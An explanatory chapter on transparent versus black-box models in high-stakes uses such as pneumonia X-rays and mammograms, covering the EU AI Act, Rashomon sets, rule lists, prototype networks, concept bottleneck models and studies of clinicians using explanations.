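The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. This would normally include the pneumonia network. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people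 who are able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. Neither article requires heatmaps or any other specific method of explanation.

These duties do not yet bind medical device manufacturers. The Act as adopted set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Manufacturers already have to provide clinical evidence under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

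Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. It applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. A patient whose physician used the pneumonia network to read an ordinary chest X-ray would generally have no right to an explanation under this article.

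## Looking for an equally accurate transparent model

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use a transparent model instead of explaining an opaque one. She calls it a "myth" that accuracy and transparency necessarily conflict, and says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the supposed trade-off as still contentious.

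The proposal combines three claims: an equally accurate transparent model exists, people can find it with reasonable effort, and experts do better with it. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, a short rule might exist that no computer could find in reasonable time, or physicians might make worse decisions with a rule they can read.

### Rules that nobody could read

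In a trivial sense, a set of rules that matches the network always exists. The pneumonia network receives 50,176 pixel values, and if each has 256 possible levels of grey, the number of possible films is finite. In principle, an engineer could write one rule for each film, such as "if the pixels have exactly these values, return 0.84". The list would match the network perfectly, and each rule would be easy to follow, but the number of rules would have more than 120,000 digits.

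The claim is useful only if it limits the model's size. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Short decision trees can fit, as can additive models, which convert each measurement into points and add them up. A formula with one weight per pixel is mathematically simple, but its 50,176 weights would not fit.

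### How many good models there are

The main theoretical reason to expect a short, accurate model is that many different models often do about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here f* is the best model available, ε is a small margin, and L(f) is the loss of model f, such as the share of cases it gets wrong. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong.

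Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. One version of their argument treats the simple models as a random sample of all models. If a share r of all models is good, the chance that none of n simple ones is good is about

(1 − r)ⁿ

If 5% of all models are good, the chance that none of 200 simple models is good is about 0.00004, so a good simple model almost certainly exists. If only 0.001% of all models are good, that chance rises to about 0.998, and a search would almost certainly fail.

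The calculation depends on the simple models being a random sample of all models. Semenova and colleagues call this sample artificial, since nobody would choose simple models that way. If every good model combines a patient's age with her blood pressure, but each of the 200 simple models uses only one measurement, then none of the simple models is good, even if 5% of all models are.

Their measurements also show that simple methods do better than random draws would. For 38 tabular data sets, they estimated the share of all decision trees seven questions deep that came within five percentage points of the lowest error rate achieved by any method. Even the shares they call large were only about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, so 200 random draws would practically never include a good model. Yet on these data sets, simple methods such as logistic regression came within about five points of the complex ones,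 probably because training searches for good models instead of drawing them at random.

Another version of the argument replaces the random sample with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must not change abruptly between models that are close together. If g is the simple model closest to f*, δ is the distance between them and K limits how fast the loss can change, then

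L(g) ≤ L(f*) + K · δ

If K · δ is no larger than ε, g belongs to the Rashomon set. This conclusion depends only on whether simple models can approximate complex ones, not on how many good models there are. A larger set just means that more of the simple models are good.

Whether simple models can imitate complex ones depends heavily on the number of inputs. For models that divide the inputs into blocks and give one answer per block, as a decision tree does, one mathematical guarantee that Semenova and colleagues list has an error proportional to

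N^(−1/d)

where N is the number of blocks and d the number of inputs. Halving this error takes 2ᵈ times as many blocks. With five blood measurements, that is 32 times as many. With 50,176 pixels, it is a number with more than 15,000 digits. A short model for a film might still exist, since the guarantee covers the worst case, but the theory gives no reason to expect one.

Semenova and colleagues also propose an easy practical test, running several standard methods on the data before looking for a transparent model. Whenever they measured a large Rashomon set, the methods performed similarly. Similar performance therefore suggests that the search may be worthwhile, though they also saw it on some data sets where the measured set was small.

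### Noise in the labels

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why large Rashomon sets might be common in medicine and criminal justice. Their explanation is that the outcomes are partly random, because nobody can predict whether a released prisoner will find a job. It has four steps:

1. Random labels make a model's measured errors vary more.
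2. Complex models then fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when checking the model and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good.

They support the last step with measurements on 19 data sets. In another experiment, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 data sets, and the number of good decision trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

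Some arithmetic shows one way noise can enlarge the set. If a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random, a model with error rate e has a measured error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · e

If two models misclassify 10% and 14% of cases, flipping a fifth of the labels raises their measured error rates to 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a margin of 3 points now includes both models.

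If the labels are wrong, the first model is still 4 points better at recognizing the disease. The software that labelled CheXNet's films can make such mistakes, so a hospital that used those labels to compare a transparent model with the network could judge the two equally accurate when the transparent model is worse.

### Three rules for predicting reoffending

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS found it in data from Broward County, Florida:

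- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares CORELS, which produces rule lists, with COMPAS, the secret commercial program that US courts use. Across ten test sets, the rule lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. The difference is far smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two are equally accurate for practical purposes.

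A judge can also see that the rule list predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including one with no record, and can object. Clerical mistakes are less likely too. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and Rudin points out that if 1% of entries contain a typing error, most forms will contain at least one. With 130 entries, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for the rule list's three facts (age, sex and prior offences).

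The comparison is weak evidence that a transparent model can replace a neural network. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without standard machine learning, and its accuracy is low. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a study by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The example does show that courts gain no accuracy from this program's secrecy.

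Transparency does not make the predictions fair either. The rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly predict arrest much more often for black people than for white people, though with the rule lists, anyone can at least work out which rule is responsible.

### The credit challenge

The credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in 2018 for explainable models of credit risk. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as about 10,000 applications for credit secured on a home, with 23 facts about each applicant. The task was to predict whether an applicant would be at least 90 days late with a payment within two years.

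Their own entry, which won a recognition award, was an additive model. It groups related facts, gives points for each, and combines the groups into one risk. For a fact called the external risk estimate, the points are:

| Estimate | Below 64 | 64 to 70 | 71 to 75 | 76 to 80 | 81 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points towards risk | 1.799 | 1.017 | 0.269 | −0.326 | −1.094 |

Training forces the points to fall as the estimate improves, so a better estimate can never count against an applicant. A loan officer can follow this calculation. But as its name suggests, the estimate is itself a score that somebody else computed, so this input is not transparent even though the model is.

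An even shorter model from IBM won first place. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that it had two rules with three conditions each and classified about 72% of applications correctly. The best model of any kind reached about 74%, which means about 200 fewer mistakes per 10,000 applications. The IBM model counts as "equally accurate", and so belongs to the Rashomon set, if the margin ε is 0.02 but not if it is 0.01.

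The contest is better evidence than COMPAS because competitors could use any method, but it also suited transparent models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the original paper on the additive model, notes that each of the 23 facts was meaningful in itself and that most methods perform almost the same on such data.

### Recent comparisons, and data without named features

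Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show that transparent models don't always perform as well as black boxes, even on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven data sets using macro F1, a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight and reaches 1 when a model classifies every case correctly. On five of them, the better of logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19.

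The paper's own model reduced those two gaps to 0.06 and less than 0.01. It is a neural network with an added sparse autoencoder, a component meant to turn the network's internal values into features people can interpret. *XNNTab* classes the model as fully interpretable, but it is much less compact than a set of three rules.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) finds a smaller but real loss of accuracy from using a transparent model. The black box had a 0.917 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. The paper also builds predictors from post-hoc explanations and finds that they score close to the black box, so it favours keeping the black box and explaining it. This is a fair reply to Rudin's argument about accuracy, but not to the argument about faithfulness.

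In her 2025 paper, Rudin concedes that hugely complex neural networks dominate vision and language. She classes these as non-noisy problems, where the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. In noisy problems, the same input can go with different outcomes, and she writes that these networks have made no impression on many of them. *Transparent AI* (2025) also expects a larger accuracy gap for data with many inputs or subtle patterns, but does not measure it.

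The pneumonia network doesn't fit neatly into this division. Its input is an image, but the problem is also noisy, because you often can't tell from the film whether the patient has pneumonia. That noise is a reason to expect that many different networks would do about equally well. But it doesn't suggest that any of them would fit on an index card, because that also requires inputs with a consistent meaning. The pixel in row 100 and column 120 may show a rib on one film and lung on the next, depending on how the patient stood.

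Sound raises the same difficulty, since one second of a patient's recorded breathing can contain thousands of numbers, none of which means anything alone. Words do have meanings, so short rules about text are at least readable. But a rule that matches "pneumonia" in a radiologist's report also matches "no sign of pneumonia". More rules can handle that phrase and others like "pneumonia cannot be excluded", but then the list is no longer short.

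Rudin's proposal for images is therefore more modest. She accepts that deep learning brings major gains there and suggests making the network itself partly transparent, for instance by having it compare parts of the film with stored examples or use named concepts.

### What the search costs

Finding the best short model is computationally harder than training a black box. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

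share of cases misclassified + λ · number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by more than one percentage point. There are so many possible lists that, according to Rudin, checking them all could take until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small data set.

CORELS avoids this by proving that it can skip most of them. Say λ is 0.005 and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of cases, for a total of 0.345. Suppose the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of all cases. Later rules can't undo those mistakes, so any list that begins with those two rules must score at least 0.35, and the program can discard all such lists at once. CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin wrote in 2025 that software can now find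 accurate short decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) is about computing whole Rashomon sets of trees efficiently.

A black box can also help in the search for an accurate transparent model. Arya and colleagues describe a semiconductor manufacturer whose engineers wanted a decision tree to predict chip quality. The team first trained an accurate neural network, then used it to weight the tree's training examples. This improved the tree's performance by about 13%.

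Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to building transparent models for tabular data, but people's time can be. Rudin accepts that transparent models may need considerable effort from analysts and subject experts, and that many organizations have nobody trained to build them. She argues that this still costs less than using a flawed model for a high-stakes decision.

Building a short rule for X-rays could take a prohibitive amount of human labor, because somebody would first have to turn each film into named facts, such as whether there is a hazy patch and where. At one minute per film, recording these facts for CheXNet's 98,637 training films would take a radiologist more than 1,600 hours. She would then have to do the same for every new patient, which would require reading the film herself.

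Companies also have little reason to look for a transparent model, because they can charge for a secret model but not easily for three published rules. Rudin considers a legal ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. The ban would be hard to enforce for tasks where nobody has searched properly, since failing to find a transparent model doesn't prove that none exists. A milder rule would only require anyone who introduces a black box to try transparent methods on the same task and report their accuracy. A company could try them carelessly, but Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this.

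### Whether people do better with a model they can read

Even a transparent model that is accurate and cheap may not improve decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), with four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

The first experiment randomly assigned participants to see a model with two inputs or one with eight, and to see its formula or only its predictions. Another group had no model. The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between those groups came from how the model looked. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the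 price themselves.

People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, the participants would have done better by adopting the model's prediction.

The model badly overpriced the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result. The eight-input formula showed the most information, was the hardest for people to predict, and led to the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

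Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing a formula disappeared. In the fourth, participants with a formula again did worse at correcting the model, but there was no significant difference among those who saw a message that the apartment was unusual. These results fit the suspicion and suggest an easy remedy, but even with the warning, seeing the formula gave people no measurable advantage in catching the mistake.

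These large, well-controlled experiments refute the assumption that showing people a simple formula will by itself help them catch its errors. They don't compare a transparent model with a neural network, since the "black box" was the same kind of formula with its workings hidden. The participants were also lay people. An estate agent might have immediately noticed the three bathrooms, as a physician might notice that a scoring rule had ignored a patient's weak immune system.

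There is little evidence from experts. The optometrists in Gomez's glaucoma study were not significantly more accurate with a transparent model's scorecard than with unexplained advice. In the credit contest, FICO asked data scientists who knew the subject to predict each model's output from its explanations, and scored the entries on how accurately and quickly the data scientists did this. The two-rule model came first, which is consistent with the apartment experiments, where short models were easier to predict. FICO didn't publish the scores or test whether anyone made better lending decisions.

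Experts may benefit more from a transparent model while it is still being built. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because the power engineers could read the simpler model, their comments helped her team find problems in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions. The semiconductor engineers used their decision tree to choose which pressures and acid concentrations to control more tightly, and the share of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. Neither case had a comparison group, so a good post-hoc explanation might have led to the same changes.

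Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues benefited from transparency this way themselves. They read the formula, saw that it would add $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there were, and so designed the apartment with three bathrooms. Similarly, a physician could study a scoring rule before her hospital adopted it, look for patients it would score wrongly, and ask for a warning to appear when one arrives.

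## Building transparent networks for images

Single pixels mean nothing to an expert, so some researchers design neural networks that first convert the image into something an expert can inspect, then predict a class from that intermediate result alone. In a prototype network, the intermediate result is a list of similarities between parts of the image and parts of stored training images. In a concept bottleneck network, it is a list of scores for named findings, such as a hazy patch. These designs don't require an accurate transparent model that works directly on pixels, whether or not an accurate transparent model always exists.

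### Comparing patches with stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet. Rudin was one of them. They wanted a network to classify birds as a birdwatcher might, by pointing out that this head looks like the head of a certain sparrow. For a chest X-ray, the steps would be:

1. Convolutional layers turn the film into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers that describe one area of the film.
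2. The network stores several prototypes for each class, ten in the bird experiments. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a cell's, and it comes from a patch of a training image.
3. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

If d is the distance between a prototype and the closest cell, the similarity is

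s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large for a close match and approaches 0 as the distance grows. Suppose a network has only two prototypes per class, and ε is 0.0001. With made-up distances, a film might produce these similarities:

| Stored patch | Class | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy area | Pneumonia | 0.2 | 1.79 |
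| Blurred heart border | Pneumonia | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Sharp blood vessels | Clear | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Dark lower corner of the lung | Clear | 3.0 | 0.29 |

If each similarity counts fully towards its own class and not at all towards the other, pneumonia scores 2.48 and clear scores 0.80. The probability of pneumonia is then

1 / (1 + e^−(2.48 − 0.80)) = 0.84

The physician can see that the hazy area contributed most. If she thinks it is only a fold of skin, she can subtract its contribution of 1.79, and the probability falls to 0.47. A heatmap doesn't allow this calculation. The network may still return a different probability for a film without the fold, because it would then match the stored patch to the next-closest cell.

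Training has three stages. In the first, the computer adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that each training image has a cell close to a prototype of its own class, and no cell close to a prototype of another class. In the second, it replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training image of the same class, so that software can display the prototype as a real patch. In the third, it adjusts the final weights. The weights connecting a prototype to other classes start at −0.5, and training pushes them towards 0 so that the network relies less on ruling classes out.

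The replacement in the second stage could change some classifications. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct classification will not change if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of about 14 points or more, so the guarantee covers only clear cases.

ProtoPNet was tested on photographs of 200 bird species, using six different networks for the convolutional layers. It was more accurate than the corresponding black box with two of these networks and less accurate with the other four. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but such a combined model can have up to 6,000 stored patches.

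### Mammograms and radiologists' markings

A prototype network can learn shortcuts like any other network. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. It classified them accurately, but the areas it matched often had no medical relevance. The team, which again included Rudin, therefore added a penalty based on radiologists' markings. A radiologist marked the informative parts of a lesion's edge on 30 images, and the other images had only a box around the lesion. In simplified form, the addition to the loss is

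penalty = similarity to the right class's prototypes outside the marked area + similarity to other classes' prototypes anywhere

The resulting network, IAIA-BL, scores three types of edge: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) and spiculated (with spikes). It then computes the risk of cancer from those scores alone:

m = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated

A final operation converts m into a probability. A radiologist can see from the formula that spikes count towards cancer and that a clearly defined edge counts most strongly against it.

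Barnett and colleagues compared IAIA-BL with radiologists' estimates of cancer risk and with a black box they had trained on the same images. The figures give the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one.

| | IAIA-BL | Black box | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of edge | 0.951 | 0.947 | |
| Cancer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

IAIA-BL matched the black box at classifying the type of edge, and may have been slightly worse at identifying cancer. The cancer comparison used only 75 test images, and IAIA-BL's score of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.94, so the real loss in performance could be zero or quite large. The comparison also favoured the black box somewhat, because the team chose the version that did best on the test images.

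The result applies to fewer than half of the masses in the collection. The team left out 620 of the 1,136, most of them because other tissue obscured the edge. A hospital would need another way to handle the excluded masses.

About 94% of the area that IAIA-BL matched most strongly lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the ordinary ProtoPNet and 45% for Grad-CAM heatmaps of the black box. Training penalized matches outside the lesion, and these results show that the penalty worked, but they don't measure whether radiologists make better decisions with the network.

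Barnett and colleagues argue that a probability alone would be little use to radiologists. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of being cancer, so outputs of 5% and 95% lead to the same action. To spare a patient a biopsy, a radiologist needs reasons to think the lesion is harmless, such as the type of edge it has.

### Naming findings before the diagnosis

*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys prototype methods in medical imaging and distinguishes them from concept bottleneck networks, which base their predictions on scores for human-defined concepts. IAIA-BL's last step has the same structure as a concept bottleneck network, with the types of edge as its concepts.

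To build a concept bottleneck network for pneumonia, an engineer needs training films with labels for the findings as well as the diagnosis. One part of the network, g, predicts the findings from the film x, and another part, h, predicts the diagnosis from the findings:

c = g(x), then p = h(c)

An engineer can use TCAV to test a network for named concepts, but the network may also use many features that nobody has named. In a concept bottleneck network, the image can affect the diagnosis only through its scores for named concepts.

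Suppose h uses two findings:

score = −1.5 + 4 · hazy patch − 1.5 · enlarged heart

The weight for an enlarged heart is negative because haze can also come from heart failure. If the network gives the hazy patch 0.9 and the enlarged heart 0.3, the score is 1.65 and the output is 0.84. The physician measures the heart on the film and finds it clearly enlarged, so she changes 0.3 to 1, and the output falls to 0.65. If she instead decides that the haze is a fold of skin and changes 0.9 to 0, the output falls to 0.12.

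She can do this without knowing how the first part of the network works, since she is correcting a claim about the patient. But the correction improves the output only if she is right about the finding and the second part responds sensibly to the corrected score. If the second part learned from scores that rarely went above 0.7, it may respond badly to a score of 1.

The design also takes more labour than a prototype network. Someone has to choose the findings and label them on many training films, while ProtoPNet needs only the class of each image. If they leave out an important sign of pneumonia, the network should not be able to use it, and accuracy may suffer.

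### Extra information in concept scores

A concept score can carry information about things other than the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose many of the pneumonia films in the training data have a marker in the corner. The first part of the network might score "hazy patch" at 0.96 on films with the marker and 0.90 on films without it. A physician would read both scores as "hazy patch present". But if the second part is flexible enough to treat scores above 0.93 differently, it can diagnose pneumonia from the marker, which isn't on the list of findings.

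Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the physician looks at a film without the marker, agrees that there is a hazy patch and changes the score from 0.90 to 1. The score is now above 0.93, so the diagnosis switches to pneumonia, even though she only confirmed what the network had already reported.

Training both parts together encourages leakage, because any hint in the concept scores that improves the diagnosis lowers the loss. Barnett and colleagues trained IAIA-BL to recognize edges first and fitted the cancer formula afterwards, so the cancer labels could not influence the edge scores. This order removes the incentive to add hints, but some may remain. For example, scores may still differ slightly between scanners, and the second part can learn to use the difference. Rounding each score to yes or no removes most such differences, but it also treats an uncertain 0.51 the same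 as a confident 0.99.

To look for leakage, an engineer can train the second part twice, once on experts' labels for the findings and once on the network's scores. If the version trained on the scores diagnoses new patients better, the scores contain information that the labels don't. That information could be a shortcut or something legitimate, such as how dense the haze is. Covering the marker and checking whether the score for the hazy patch changes would help to tell which.

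### Patches that look alike only to the network

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks like ProtoPNet, gives the usual reasons for calling them interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two reasons follow from the design. The third might be false for a given network, because opaque convolutional layers still determine which patches count as similar. In the example above, the physician can check the addition but not the squared distance of 0.2.

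In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that people can understand ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They used bird photographs to test whether each kind of similarity implies the other.

First they looked for patches that the network treats as similar but people do not. They added noise too faint to see, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. In one example, the network had correctly matched a stored head to the bird's head in the photograph. With the noise, it matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity. It still classified all the noisy photographs correctly, so a user could not have noticed the problem from its answers. Such noise has to be calculated, however, so it would hardly occur by accident in a hospital.

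The second experiment is more realistic. The team saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces in the image. On compressed test photographs of these species, the network found strong matches in sensible places. On the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people, similarities and accuracy both fell sharply. The network had used the compression as a shortcut, but the matched patches showed only parts of birds.

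Medical collections could easily contain this kind of shortcut. In DeGrave's study of COVID-19 classifiers, for instance, the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so the two groups may well have differed in compression. A prototype network trained on them could match one cloudy lung to another partly because both files were compressed the same way.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Much of their evidence consists of example images. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

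*HIVE* (2021) compared networks' similarity scores with people's ratings of the same pairs of patches. It found practically no correlation (0.06) for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. It found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either, but the reported statistics suggest that this comparison used only about ten data points.

The boxes around the patches can also mislead. Le and colleagues point out that each cell in a deep network draws on a large area of the image, which overlaps with its neighbours' areas. A match shown as a box on the lower lung may therefore depend partly on pixels outside the box. Engineers can reduce this problem by designing the convolutional layers so that each cell covers a smaller area.

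Before Hoffmann's experiments, Chen and colleagues had already made the main argument for their networks, which is that the similarities, unlike a post-hoc explanation, are part of how the network classifies the image. Barnett and colleagues had added that experts can remove medically irrelevant prototypes, and that a radiologist can check each match and overrule the network.

This is a good reason to prefer prototypes to heatmaps, since the physician knows that the 1.79 for the hazy area went into the score. But she can't tell from that number why the network rated the two areas as similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining ProtoPNet's prototypes. If a prototype network needs such a method, its users again depend on a post-hoc explanation, and somebody has to check that the explanation is faithful.

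Few researchers have run such checks on medical images. Le and colleagues found 486 studies that used prototypes, up to November 2026, and analysed 101 of them in detail. Of the 101, 26 explain their predictions by showing parts of images or whole cases. Many of the others use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning to outline organs from a few labelled scans. Only four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful, for example by removing the matched area and running the network again.

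### Evidence from clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a version of ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician. The participants estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first without help, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its explanation as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanation showed similar areas in the current image and in training images of known age.

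| | Average error | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 |
| With the network's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 |

The network's estimate clearly helped participants. The further gain in accuracy from the explanation was not significant, but their confidence rose significantly. Six participants did better with explanations than with the estimate alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

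Sonographers who found the explanations helpful tended to have improved. In the eye-tracking study of intensive-care physicians, by contrast, usefulness ratings were unrelated to how often the physicians looked at an explanation. But the sonographers gave their opinions after the last stage, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as experience, predicted who would benefit.

The comments fit Hoffmann's concern about similarity. One participant complained that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image", and that the box was sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the front. Another lost interest in the network's estimates and stopped looking at them. The explanations were also incomplete because the team displayed only four prototypes per image to keep them readable. On average, these accounted for 80% of the network's score.

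Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the small gain in the last stage. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye. Specialists who already compare images by appearance might get more from prototypes. Ud Din and colleagues describe another study of ProtoPNet, in which explanations made clinicians more confident in the network's predictions whether right or wrong, so greater confidence doesn't show that clinicians have learned when to rely on the network.

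The largest clinical test of concept explanations in Ud Din and colleagues' review involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who used a concept bottleneck network for obstetric ultrasound. The clinicians found explanations that outlined parts of the anatomy useful in 72.4% of cases. The reviewers rate the study as having a low risk of bias, but they don't list it among those that measured decisions or over-reliance. The study is good evidence that clinicians welcome this kind of explanation, but it doesn't establish whether they work better with it.

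*Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) suggests one way they might. In this small trial, a network, apparently also a concept bottleneck model, told users whether an ultrasound image met the standard for a certain view of the fetus and which anatomical landmarks were visible. Without the explanation, two participants found it hard to tell what was missing from an image. Someone holding an ultrasound probe can respond to a missing landmark immediately by moving the probe and see on the screen whether the landmark appears, but a physician reading a finished X-ray can't check an explanation this way.

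Pesapane and colleagues found 14 studies of explanations for mammography up to January 2026. Six used networks that were interpretable by design, but none of the 14 tested whether explanations help radiologists read mammograms. Only two examined the explanations on data from elsewhere. In one of these, Moffett and colleagues ran IAIA-BL on images from other hospitals. The network still matched the relevant parts of the lesions, even where its accuracy on some tasks had fallen. A radiologist at one of those hospitals could not have told from the matches that the network was making more mistakes.
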